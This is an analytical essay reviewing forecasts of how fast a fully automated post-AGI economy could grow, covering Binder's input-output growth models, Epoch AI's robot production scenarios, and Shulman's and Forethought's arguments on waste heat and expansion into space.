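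Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency and 168-hour operation, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. With lags included and all output reinvested, the economy would double in 9 to 14 months. The growth rates are calculated as if machines wear out with age. If they wore out in proportion to their use instead, the free-labour rates would be 0.025 lower at emergency operation and 0.09 lower at 168 hours.

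At these costs, robots and computing hardly slow growth. Robot factories make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. But in Binder's revised results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lowers growth at emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 10 or 11 months to 18. Binder therefore overstated his case when he wrote in August 2026 that such an increase would make no significant difference.

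The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. At the server rental price Binder uses, the computing that replaces one worker costs about $1,100 a year. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, it would cost about $108,000 a year, more than the $70,000 wage. Commenting under the name djbinder, he accepted that a thousandfold increase in the computing needed could slow growth considerably, but he expected the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

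In the same comment, Binder is sceptical that computer chip factories would hold back growth, though they are complex and slow to build. He argues that they make up only a small part of the capital stock, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more of them. He adds that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. This is a real possibility, because total capital is reported for only about 70 groups of industries. The model therefore gives chip plants the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the computer and electronics industry.

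### The same calculation for other countries

To see whether the American data are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at their current operating hours. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate output, and Britain, whose capital data look faulty. Growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with an average of 0.54, or a doubling in 1.3 years.

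The figure for the United States is 0.54 in this dataset, compared with 0.61 at the same hours in the detailed tables. The OECD tables have only 45 sectors, and averaging fast and slow industries together lowers the result. The comparison between countries is good evidence that the answer doesn't come from a quirk of American accounting. It can't test the assumptions about robots, since every country's figure is calculated as if labour were free. The dataset is also missing China, the largest manufacturer. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder suggests that developing countries might grow faster because they use more labour and less capital, but he couldn't find detailed enough tables to check.

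### Ore grades and copper

Companies tend to mine the best deposits first, so a larger economy has to dig deeper and process more rock. Binder estimates that this would slow growth only slightly. Over the first several doublings, he expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much, which together lower the growth rate by only 0.02 a year. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, growth at emergency operation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

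Copper is the hardest case among the bulk industrial metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means processing twice as much rock, so Binder assumes that capital per tonne of copper rises in inverse proportion to the grade. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly that much again. The worst ore in use would then contain 0.37% copper and require 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today. The figures would be 0.25% and 2.0 times for an economy five times as large, and 0.15% and 3.3 times for one ten times as large.

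At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains of ore. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder acknowledges that a smooth projection probably breaks down at ten times the present economy. By the same reasoning, an economy of that size would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, while estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are 5 or 6 billion tonnes.

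The claim that metals won't slow growth therefore depends heavily on substitution. The case is strong for copper. To carry the same current, an aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium, which is among the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Some other metals have worse substitutes. For example, magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy. The estimates also stop at a tenfold expansion, or a little over three doublings, whereas energy use would have to double about 13 times to match the sunlight that reaches Earth.

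### Running short of oil

Unlike copper, most oil is burned. Binder estimates that about a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three more capital stocks of the present size, which would use all 1,500 billion barrels and leave none for transport or chemicals. Natural gas would begin to run short when the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for far more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

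An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly because solar farms and nuclear plants tie up more capital. Binder replaces every three units of fuel in a recipe with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste less energy. Demand for electricity then rises 1.4-fold. At emergency operation and projected 2030 costs, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 on nuclear power (a doubling time of 1.4 years) and 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage (1.5 years). At 2023 costs, growth on solar with storage is 0.37 a year (1.9 years). Four hours of storage would not keep an aluminium smelter running through the night, so relying on solar power alone would cost more than these estimates assume.

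The main series of results includes only part of this slowdown. In it, Binder doubles the capital that mining and fossil fuels require, to account for both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, and growth falls only to 0.70. Starting from the solar figure of 0.45 and applying roughly the same lags gives growth of about 0.40 a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years instead of 1.2. Binder gives a similar answer in his August article, where doublings without fossil fuels take closer to two years than one, so the popular figure of "doubling every year" describes an economy that still burns coal, oil and gas.

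### How delays slow growth

A machine that starts work L years after it is built has to serve an economy that has grown by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the growth rate. Binder therefore multiplies the capital that each industry needs by e^(gL). Faster growth raises this capital requirement, which in turn slows growth, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate converges.

In the one-good example, a lag of one year changes the equation from g × 1.0 = 0.45 to

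g × 1.0 × e^g = 0.45

The solution is g = 0.325, because 0.325 × e^0.325 is about 0.45. The economy doubles in 2.1 years instead of 1.5. This version applies the lag only to new capital. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* also applies it to replacements for worn-out capital, which lowers g to 0.315 in the example.

The average lag is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. The main results assume an average lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days and thinks that robot crews working day and night could build in three to six months. Slower construction would reduce growth but not change the overall conclusion. With average lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the growth rate at emergency operation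 would be 0.46 per year, or a doubling every 18 months.

Lags matter more as everything else improves. In the third part, Binder shows that once the lag is as long as the doubling time, making capital more productive speeds up growth only logarithmically. If the capital in the one-good economy became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to eight weeks without a lag, but only to about six and a half months with the one-year lag.

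### Consumption, demand and the tasks left to people

People consume part of what an economy makes. To allow for this, Binder uses a standard model from the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

growth rate = (von Neumann rate − ρ) / η

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly because a catastrophe might stop them from enjoying it. The elasticity η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and estimates usually range from 1 to 2. The last row of Binder's results fits ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, with people reinvesting a little over half of the surplus left after intermediate inputs and wear.

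This is far more than rich countries reinvest today. If the owners of the machines reinvested only a fifth of the surplus, a doubling at emergency operation would take about six years. Binder mainly replies that competition would push saving up. He imagines two countries of equal size whose economies could grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the output of the second after two years. Binder also points out that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services going to people. That figure assumes a ten-month doubling time with full reinvestment, which is too fast once lags are included. With lags, the economy would double every 28 months.

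A related objection is that people will run out of things to want. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting goods that would become affordable only with cheaper production. This is a good reply for the first three or four doublings of output. After that, growth would stay at the maximum rate only if owners wanted more machines for some other purpose, such as military power.

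Binder's response to the problem of tasks that resist automation is that he expects 20-fold growth before labour runs short again. Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" can be anywhere in the economy, so they would hold back his machine economy sooner only if some of them were in mining, metals, construction or machine building. For example, one of these industries might need a repair that only people could do.

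In the first part of the series, Binder concludes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. His results support this as far as ores and construction times are concerned, but they don't rule out slow growth caused by low saving. An economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 would grow about 3% a year if its owners put only 5% of the surplus into new capital.

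In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. When Vasco Grilo shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, he commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables contain no information about when AI will be able to do all the work, who will own the machines or what governments will allow. Binder argues that competition between states and firms would lead someone to choose rapid growth, but the growth rate could be correct even if that argument were wrong.

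### Faster methods and physical limits

Binder considers a one-year doubling conservative, because manufacturers chose today's methods for an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* looks for faster methods among those that industry already uses or once used. For example, a mine without human workers needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department. Removing such costs and cutting construction delays to the shortest anyone has demonstrated raises growth at emergency operation to 0.88 a year. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and more labour-intensive methods raise it to about 1.3 or 1.4.

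Older production methods would also raise growth. The free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which tied up more capital for each unit of output. When robots are cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and little machinery becomes the better choice. Binder selects the best method from five different years for each of 97 comparable goods, and growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year with most of the other improvements included. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He regards most of the individual gains as uncertain and did not recalculate resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

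A commenter on the third part estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a machine shop in which everything is five times smaller, arguing that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink. The commenter admitted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small machines would also have to be used to build full-sized ones before most customers could use the output.

Present-day solar farms would cancel most of the gains from better methods. In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, an economy on fossil fuels without the equipment meant for people grows at up to 1.15 a year. The same economy on solar power grows at 0.48, so it doubles in 17 months instead of 7. This is why Binder designed the minimal solar power system that could double in 16 days.

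The first physical limit on that system is the Gibbs free energy, the minimum energy needed to turn ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice this minimum, so better chemistry can't save much. Most of the saving comes from using less material. Binder's solar panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. If every process reached its chemical minimum, the system's energy payback time would fall from about ten days to a little over three.

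The factories that make the system also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has less time to recover that energy because most of its factories are new. This adds a term that increases with the growth rate:

1 = 10.4g + 154g²

Here g is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time of the system in days, and 154, in square days, represents the energy in the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days, which lags lengthen to 16. For Binder's four designs, with and without storage and long-distance transmission, the limit on the doubling time with lags ranges from 9 to 23 days. Even if moving materials took twelve days at each step of the supply chain, the limit would be no more than about a month.

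Some algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live on sunlight) double even faster, as often as every couple of hours. Binder doesn't think anything like them could run an economy, because they can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face much the same constraints as his design and double in weeks. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

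The rest of the economy would have to grow as fast as the power system. With present methods, even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### Table entries that would not hold off Earth

Binder does not model space. He limits the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* to systems that someone could plausibly build on Earth, and Moorhouse doesn't list space among the interview's topics. Applying the growth rates to the Moon or the asteroids requires assuming that the same recipes work there, and several would not.

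An input-output table lists only what businesses pay for. Air is free, so it has no row, although furnaces and engines burn fuel with its oxygen and factories use it for cooling. Binder's storage batteries also use air, and the air around his power lines insulates them. Water is listed, but its price is low because rain and rivers supply it. In a place without air, rain or rivers, an industry would have to mine or import its oxygen and water, and the equipment for this would add to the capital that every other sector needs.

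Fossil fuels would be unavailable too, which rules out the faster growth rates in the main results and leaves those for solar or nuclear power. Oil and gas are also raw materials. Plastic sheets account for about half of the energy used to make Binder's solar panel, and their carbon comes from fossil deposits. An industry without such deposits would need another source of carbon or a different panel.

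Roads account for $4.9 trillion of the capital in Binder's model, and an industry in space would have to build their equivalent from nothing. Distances on Earth are also short, and transport takes little energy. According to the fourth part of the series, moving a kilogram 1,000 kilometres takes 0.3 megajoules, while making a kilogram of steel takes about 13. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes at least 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, before launcher losses.

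Travel time could matter more than energy. If an economy would double every year without lags, but all its new capital had to wait two years before starting work, the lag formula implies that it would double every two years. With an eight-year wait, it would double every four years. Industry that used local materials and built close to its mines would avoid most of this delay, so the slowdown depends on how much each site has to import.

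Some entries would improve in space. Binder assumes that a sunny site on Earth receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, while a collector in permanent sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,361. The collector would need no storage for the night, and a factory beside it would need no long power line. The panel accounts for only about a sixth of the energy needed to build his 1,000-kilometre design, and storage, cables and converters account for the rest. A solar-powered industry in orbit might therefore recover the energy used to build it faster than one on the ground, if it could make the panels from materials within reach.

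## From today's robot production to the first fast doublings

Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year applies to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction, and does not show how long that shift would take. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly factories could increase robot production. The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* models the shift across the whole American economy.

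### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière looked at five types of robot.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but it is a poor guide to industrial robots. Drones and wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuums, account for nearly 99% of the units, and neither could build a factory. Robotic arms do work in factories, and their production is growing slowest.

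Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work.

Humanoid production has kept up its pace so far. Doubling every six months from the 2025 figure would give about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two other worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. A different Chinese industry report put the country's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid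 robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference of only one doubling.

A single company can grow even faster from a small base. The robot maker Figure went from building one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days, so its production rate doubled about every 26 days. It had delivered just over 350 of that model, which is about two weeks' output at the new rate.

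Today's humanoids do little useful work. Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, leans towards attributing this more to their limited intelligence than to their bodies. If that is right, better AI could create enormous demand for robots before there are factories to build them.

### What happened when demand jumped

To estimate how production would respond, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product, and compared yearly growth before and after the shock. American fighter aircraft production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the shock and 2.8 a year after it, so the yearly growth factor became 2.2 times as high. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91, making it 1.4 times as high.

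They take this range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they find most comparable. Synthetic rubber in wartime America is far above the range, as production went from no growth to multiplying by 4.65 a year. Small piloted drones for the war in Ukraine are below it, at about 1.2.

Applying this range to robots shortens the doubling time for quadrupeds to between 5 and 8 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for mature types. Robotic arms are growing so slowly that, by the same calculation, they would still take about 20 months to double with an acceleration of 1.4. It is unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production did in the wartime cases. A robot that could do most manual jobs would attract more money than any of these products did, but a government at war can order car factories to make tanks.

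### Factories and reducers

Production can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière expect opening one to take six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant would take six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of factory, about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. The floor area estimate depends on a target that nobody has met. Agility, an American robot maker, hopes to build 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant, and they assume it will manage 60% of that. The plant now makes 150 to 500 a year, so at its present productivity, making 10 million a year would require 12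 to 40 times as much space as they estimate.

Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, or torque. A reducer trades speed for torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

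The limit on humanoid production comes from two kinds of reducer. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six, mainly in joints that bear weight such as the thighs:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Each humanoid uses four, so the supply is again enough for only 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times as many as were made in 2025, and it assumes that other industries give up all the reducers they buy now. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, though simple grippers are often enough for warehouse work.

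Reducers are easier to scale up than computer chips because they need no clean rooms and require precision in micrometres instead of nanometres. Current expansion plans would double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would pass 1 million in 2028, about the most that doubled reducer output would allow. In 2030 it would reach 16 million, eight times what quadrupled reducer output would allow. The present trend therefore can't last to 2030 unless reducer makers expand much faster than planned.

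### Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand rises massively at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at the wartime rates would bring this to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates based on factories and parts are lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

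These scenarios assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière leave out AI management and mostly set aside robots that build robots. They expect such robots to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production, so their figures describe the start of an industrial explosion better than its later course.

### Binder's transition model

Binder begins with a simple case in the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*. Investors put a fixed share f of GDP into a fully automated sector every year, and the sector also reinvests everything it makes. Its capital grows at the von Neumann rate g, plus the new investment. If k is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, the sector matches the size of the existing economy after

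T = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

This takes about five years with an investment of 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years with 0.1%. Halving the investment never adds more than one doubling time, so even a small group of investors could start the process. But the formula assumes that the rest of the economy can supply whatever the automated sector orders, and the machine tools that sector would need most are in short supply.

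The full model accounts for this by dividing the economy into 71 sectors. At each moment, a planner chooses how much of each sector's capacity to use and what new capital to build. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows, and investment can use only what remains after intermediate inputs, wear and consumption. The planner aims for the mix of industries that grows fastest. Binder bases this on the turnpike theorem, under which the best long-run plan is to move to that mix quickly, whatever goods the planner ultimately wants, and to switch to producing those goods near the end.

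In the basic version, consumption and net exports stay at today's level, and new capital starts work immediately. Machinery and metal production double within months because they are now so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the main sectors to double because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. They double in 4.3 years if factories keep their present hours, or in 2.4 years if every plant moves to round-the-clock emergency operation.

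The shorter time is optimistic even for a fully automated economy. Companies would need workers for extra shifts before there were robots to staff them. Saving would also have to pass 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth, and Binder agrees that no real economy would hold consumption constant for that long.

Binder therefore also limits saving to a fixed share of output and keeps consumption in every sector at or above today's level. These results assume emergency operation.

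| Maximum share of output saved | Average lag | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | more than 10 |

The second row matches the forecast in Binder's August article, in which electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. If people saved only a fifth of output, the first doubling would take up to six years even without lags.

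Tearing down existing capital for reuse would save at most a few months. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and houses are of little use for building factories.

A real build-up would probably take longer than the modeled one, because investors would have to guess at each other's plans, while the model's planner finds the fastest possible path. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and factories might employ more people during the boom. The build-up could be shorter than modeled because the model starts from the American economy of 2017, and companies may build much more capital equipment before AGI arrives. It might also be shorter in China, which makes nearly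 all the world's humanoid robots and builds factories faster.

### How well the two studies agree

Epoch AI's study starts from present technology and production and adds a jump in demand, whereas Binder assumes AGI and full automation from the first day. Epoch AI's scenarios give the number of robots made per year, while Binder gives the number in existence, which rises from near zero to more than 20 million around the fourth year of emergency operation.

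To compare them, suppose humanoid production grows by a constant percentage each year, from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030. Factories would make about 4 to 8 million humanoids in those three years. If that growth continued for a fourth year, the four-year total would be about 13 to 28 million, which is close to Binder's figure.

In the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder also finds the two broadly comparable, after allowing for the time it takes to open the first robot factories. But this supports only his robot numbers, because Denain and Rivière didn't study power plants. In his model, robots are a small part of the capital and electricity is the slow part.

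The model could also miss a shortage like the one in reducers. With only 71 sectors, it groups gear makers with all other machinery makers, as if any of them could start producing reducers at once. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example from chipmaking. Factories make only about 65 of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips each year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Shortages of this kind would lengthen the build-up, but they need not slow later doublings if the industry behind the shortage can grow as fast as the rest once it is large enough.

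### The build-up compared with later doublings

With half-year lags and saving above 70%, utilities in Binder's model double after 4.1 years and quadruple after 6.0. In the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*, an economy with the same lags and the fastest-growing mix of industries grows at 0.58 a year and doubles every 1.2 years. Two doublings at that pace would take 2.4 years, so the build-up costs

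6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6 years

or three doublings. At any later date, the economy is about an eighth of the size it would have reached by growing at the full rate from the start.

The delay matters more if later growth is faster. After nine doublings, energy use would reach the limit that Davidson and Hadshar assume for Earth. The first two doublings take 6.0 years in each row below, and the other seven take the time shown.

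| Time for each later doubling | Years for nine doublings | Share of that time spent on the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 14.4 | 42% |
| 3 months | 7.8 | 77% |
| 1 month | 6.6 | 91% |

If later doublings took a month instead of 1.2 years, each would be about 14 times as fast, but energy use would reach the limit only about twice as soon. Technology good enough for monthly doublings would probably also shorten the build-up, an effect that Binder's transition model leaves out. But companies would have to build the first robot factories and power plants with the equipment they already had, so the build-up is unlikely to shorten as much as the later doublings.

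## Shulman and Forethought on why growth would leave Earth

Energy use on Earth can double only a limited number of times before it overheats the planet. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that a fully automated economy would reach that limit quickly and that most further growth would happen elsewhere in the solar system. Davidson, writing for Forethought, starts from competition between countries and argues that the first country to take the resources of space could keep an economic lead permanently. Both compare the energy available on Earth with the much larger amount beyond it, and both assume that industry could move into space.

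### Shulman's case for doublings in months

In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman explained why he expects very fast growth. He restated his main reasons a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He thinks the transition will more likely than not clearly begin within 20 years, and he expects the economy to double in well under a year once it does. He reasons by comparing what chips, robots and solar panels cost with what they can produce.

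Chips give the shortest time. Shulman estimates that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2024, has close to the computing power of a human brain. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip that did the same work day and night would pay for another in under two weeks. He acknowledges that the chip has less memory than a brain and that its price assumes manufacturers will use their equipment for years. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment.

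We can correct for this in the same way as for the price of robots. If chip plants must double in the same time T, in years, as the chips themselves, then

876,000 × T = 30,000 × (1 + 100 / (70 × T))

where $876,000 is a year's earnings at $100 an hour. The solution is T = 0.24, or just under three months. This is too long in one respect, because much of the chip's price is Nvidia's markup and doesn't pay for plants. It is too short in others, because it leaves out the companies that build TSMC's machines and assumes that the work stays worth $100 an hour however many chips there are.

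Shulman's figures for robots resemble Davidson and Hadshar's, and he also concludes that a robot could pay for itself in well under a year. For energy, he cites studies in which thin-film solar panels in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Building new factories would lengthen this time. But the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he thinks another tenfold improvement would let the energy supply double in a month. This inference is loose, because a panel can get cheaper without taking less energy to make. Binder's later design, which doubles in 16 days, is better evidence that a month is possible, though only for the power system.

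The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman thought much of this trend comes from scarce food and the time animals spend learning. In six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults, and developers can copy a trained AI instead of raising a new one. The point about copying seems right, but the chickens are weaker evidence because they don't have to produce their own feed.

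### How much heat Earth can shed

Shulman expects growth on Earth to end when some natural resource runs out, and 80,000 Hours describes waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around. Miners can use poorer ores and solar farms can spread across the oceans, but nearly all the energy an economy uses becomes heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Shulman points out that with enough nuclear power plants, the oceans would eventually boil.

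The size of the warming follows from a standard law of physics. Earth absorbs about 69% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and to keep a steady temperature it must radiate the same amount. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power P that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. For small changes, this means

ΔT / T = ¼ × ΔP / P

Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight therefore raises the temperature by 0.25%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 254 kelvin (−19°C), and 0.25% of that is 0.63 degrees. The surface averages about 288 kelvin because greenhouse gases trap heat, and 0.25% of that is 0.72 degrees.

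This gives a warming of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 degrees before feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Climate scientists expect feedbacks to multiply the direct warming from carbon dioxide by two or three, and they would probably have a similar effect here.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power in watts | Doublings above present energy use | Warming before feedbacks |
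|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (present energy use) | 2 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 6 | 0.6 to 0.7°C |
| 5% | 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 8 | 3.1 to 3.5°C |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 9 | 6.1 to 6.9°C |

At one doubling a year, energy use would reach the 1% level in six years. With the slower build-up in Binder's transition model, it would take about 11 years.

Accepting more warming would not postpone the limit for long, since ten times as much heat is only 3.3 more doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. The formula behind the table gives about 40 degrees.

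People could raise the limit by reflecting sunlight. Mirrors in orbit or brighter clouds that reflected 1% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs would cancel the warming from an equal amount of waste heat. They would have to stay in place for as long as the energy use continued, and losing 10% or more of the sunlight would be a serious problem too.

### Why the source of the power matters

The heat limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the planet. Fission and fusion release energy stored in atoms, and fossil fuels release energy that plants captured millions of years ago, so all three add to the heat from the Sun. Power beamed down from collectors in space adds heat too, because most of the light they catch would have missed Earth.

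Solar panels on Earth hardly change the planet's total heat, because the ground or the sea would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The panels turn part of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it.

The exception is light that the surface used to reflect. Suppose a bright desert absorbs 65% of the sunlight on it, while solar panels absorb 90% and turn 25% into electricity. The panels absorb an extra 25% of the sunlight, the same amount they deliver as electricity, so each kilowatt of electricity adds a kilowatt of heat. Panels floating on dark seawater would add almost none. Beamed power adds a little over one kilowatt of heat for each kilowatt delivered, because some is lost in the air and at the receiver. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds three kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity.

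Shulman considers capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is nine or ten doublings above present energy use. He calculates that this would supply a million watts for each person alive. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, that would be enough to run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. Generating the same power with reactors would warm the planet by roughly 5 to 10 degrees, even before counting climate feedbacks.

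The choice of power source therefore changes the limit by only three or four doublings. Matching the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings, so at least 34 of them would have to happen off Earth.

### The room beyond Earth

Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. The energy figure is the ratio of the Sun's total output to the light that Earth intercepts. The capacity to shed heat grows with it because every collector in orbit also radiates heat. A flat black plate facing the Sun at Earth's distance and radiating from both sides settles at about 58°C. Many machines could work at that temperature, and their heat would escape without warming Earth.

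Computing would be the easiest industry to move, because it needs mainly power and cooling and its product is information. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests moving such industries into space so that people can leave the oceans empty if they want to. The site's introduction gives the example of AI researchers that run on orbiting chips, design drugs, and send the designs back to Earth.

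Waste heat might not push industry off the planet, though. Like greenhouse gases, it warms every country regardless of who releases it, so a country that kept building on Earth would gain all the extra output and suffer only part of the warming. Shulman raises the possibility of national heat quotas, perhaps in proportion to population or past economic output. Without such an agreement, the planet could overheat before building in space became cheaper than building on Earth.

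Rivalry gives states a more direct reason to leave Earth. Shulman imagines a state whose robots double 12 times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase. By the time rivals a year behind had the same technology, its machines might already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. Natural resources would then limit industry, so the state's lead could last indefinitely.

One year looks too short for this because of travel time. The lowest-energy route to Ceres, the largest body in the main asteroid belt, takes about 15 months, and faster routes need more fuel. The scenario is more plausible for the Moon, which is days away.

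Shulman hopes countries would avoid growing at the maximum speed, and he says people who favour growth might accept doubling every year instead of every month. He thinks the great powers would have to agree on a slower pace, since each would fear that the others were growing faster.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on off-world resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial output to double every few years or even months at first, based on how fast companies now build factories and robots. They infer from the growth of living organisms that output could double in days or weeks at its peak rate. They give no date for industry in space. The closest estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that AI will probably match total human research effort within two decades.

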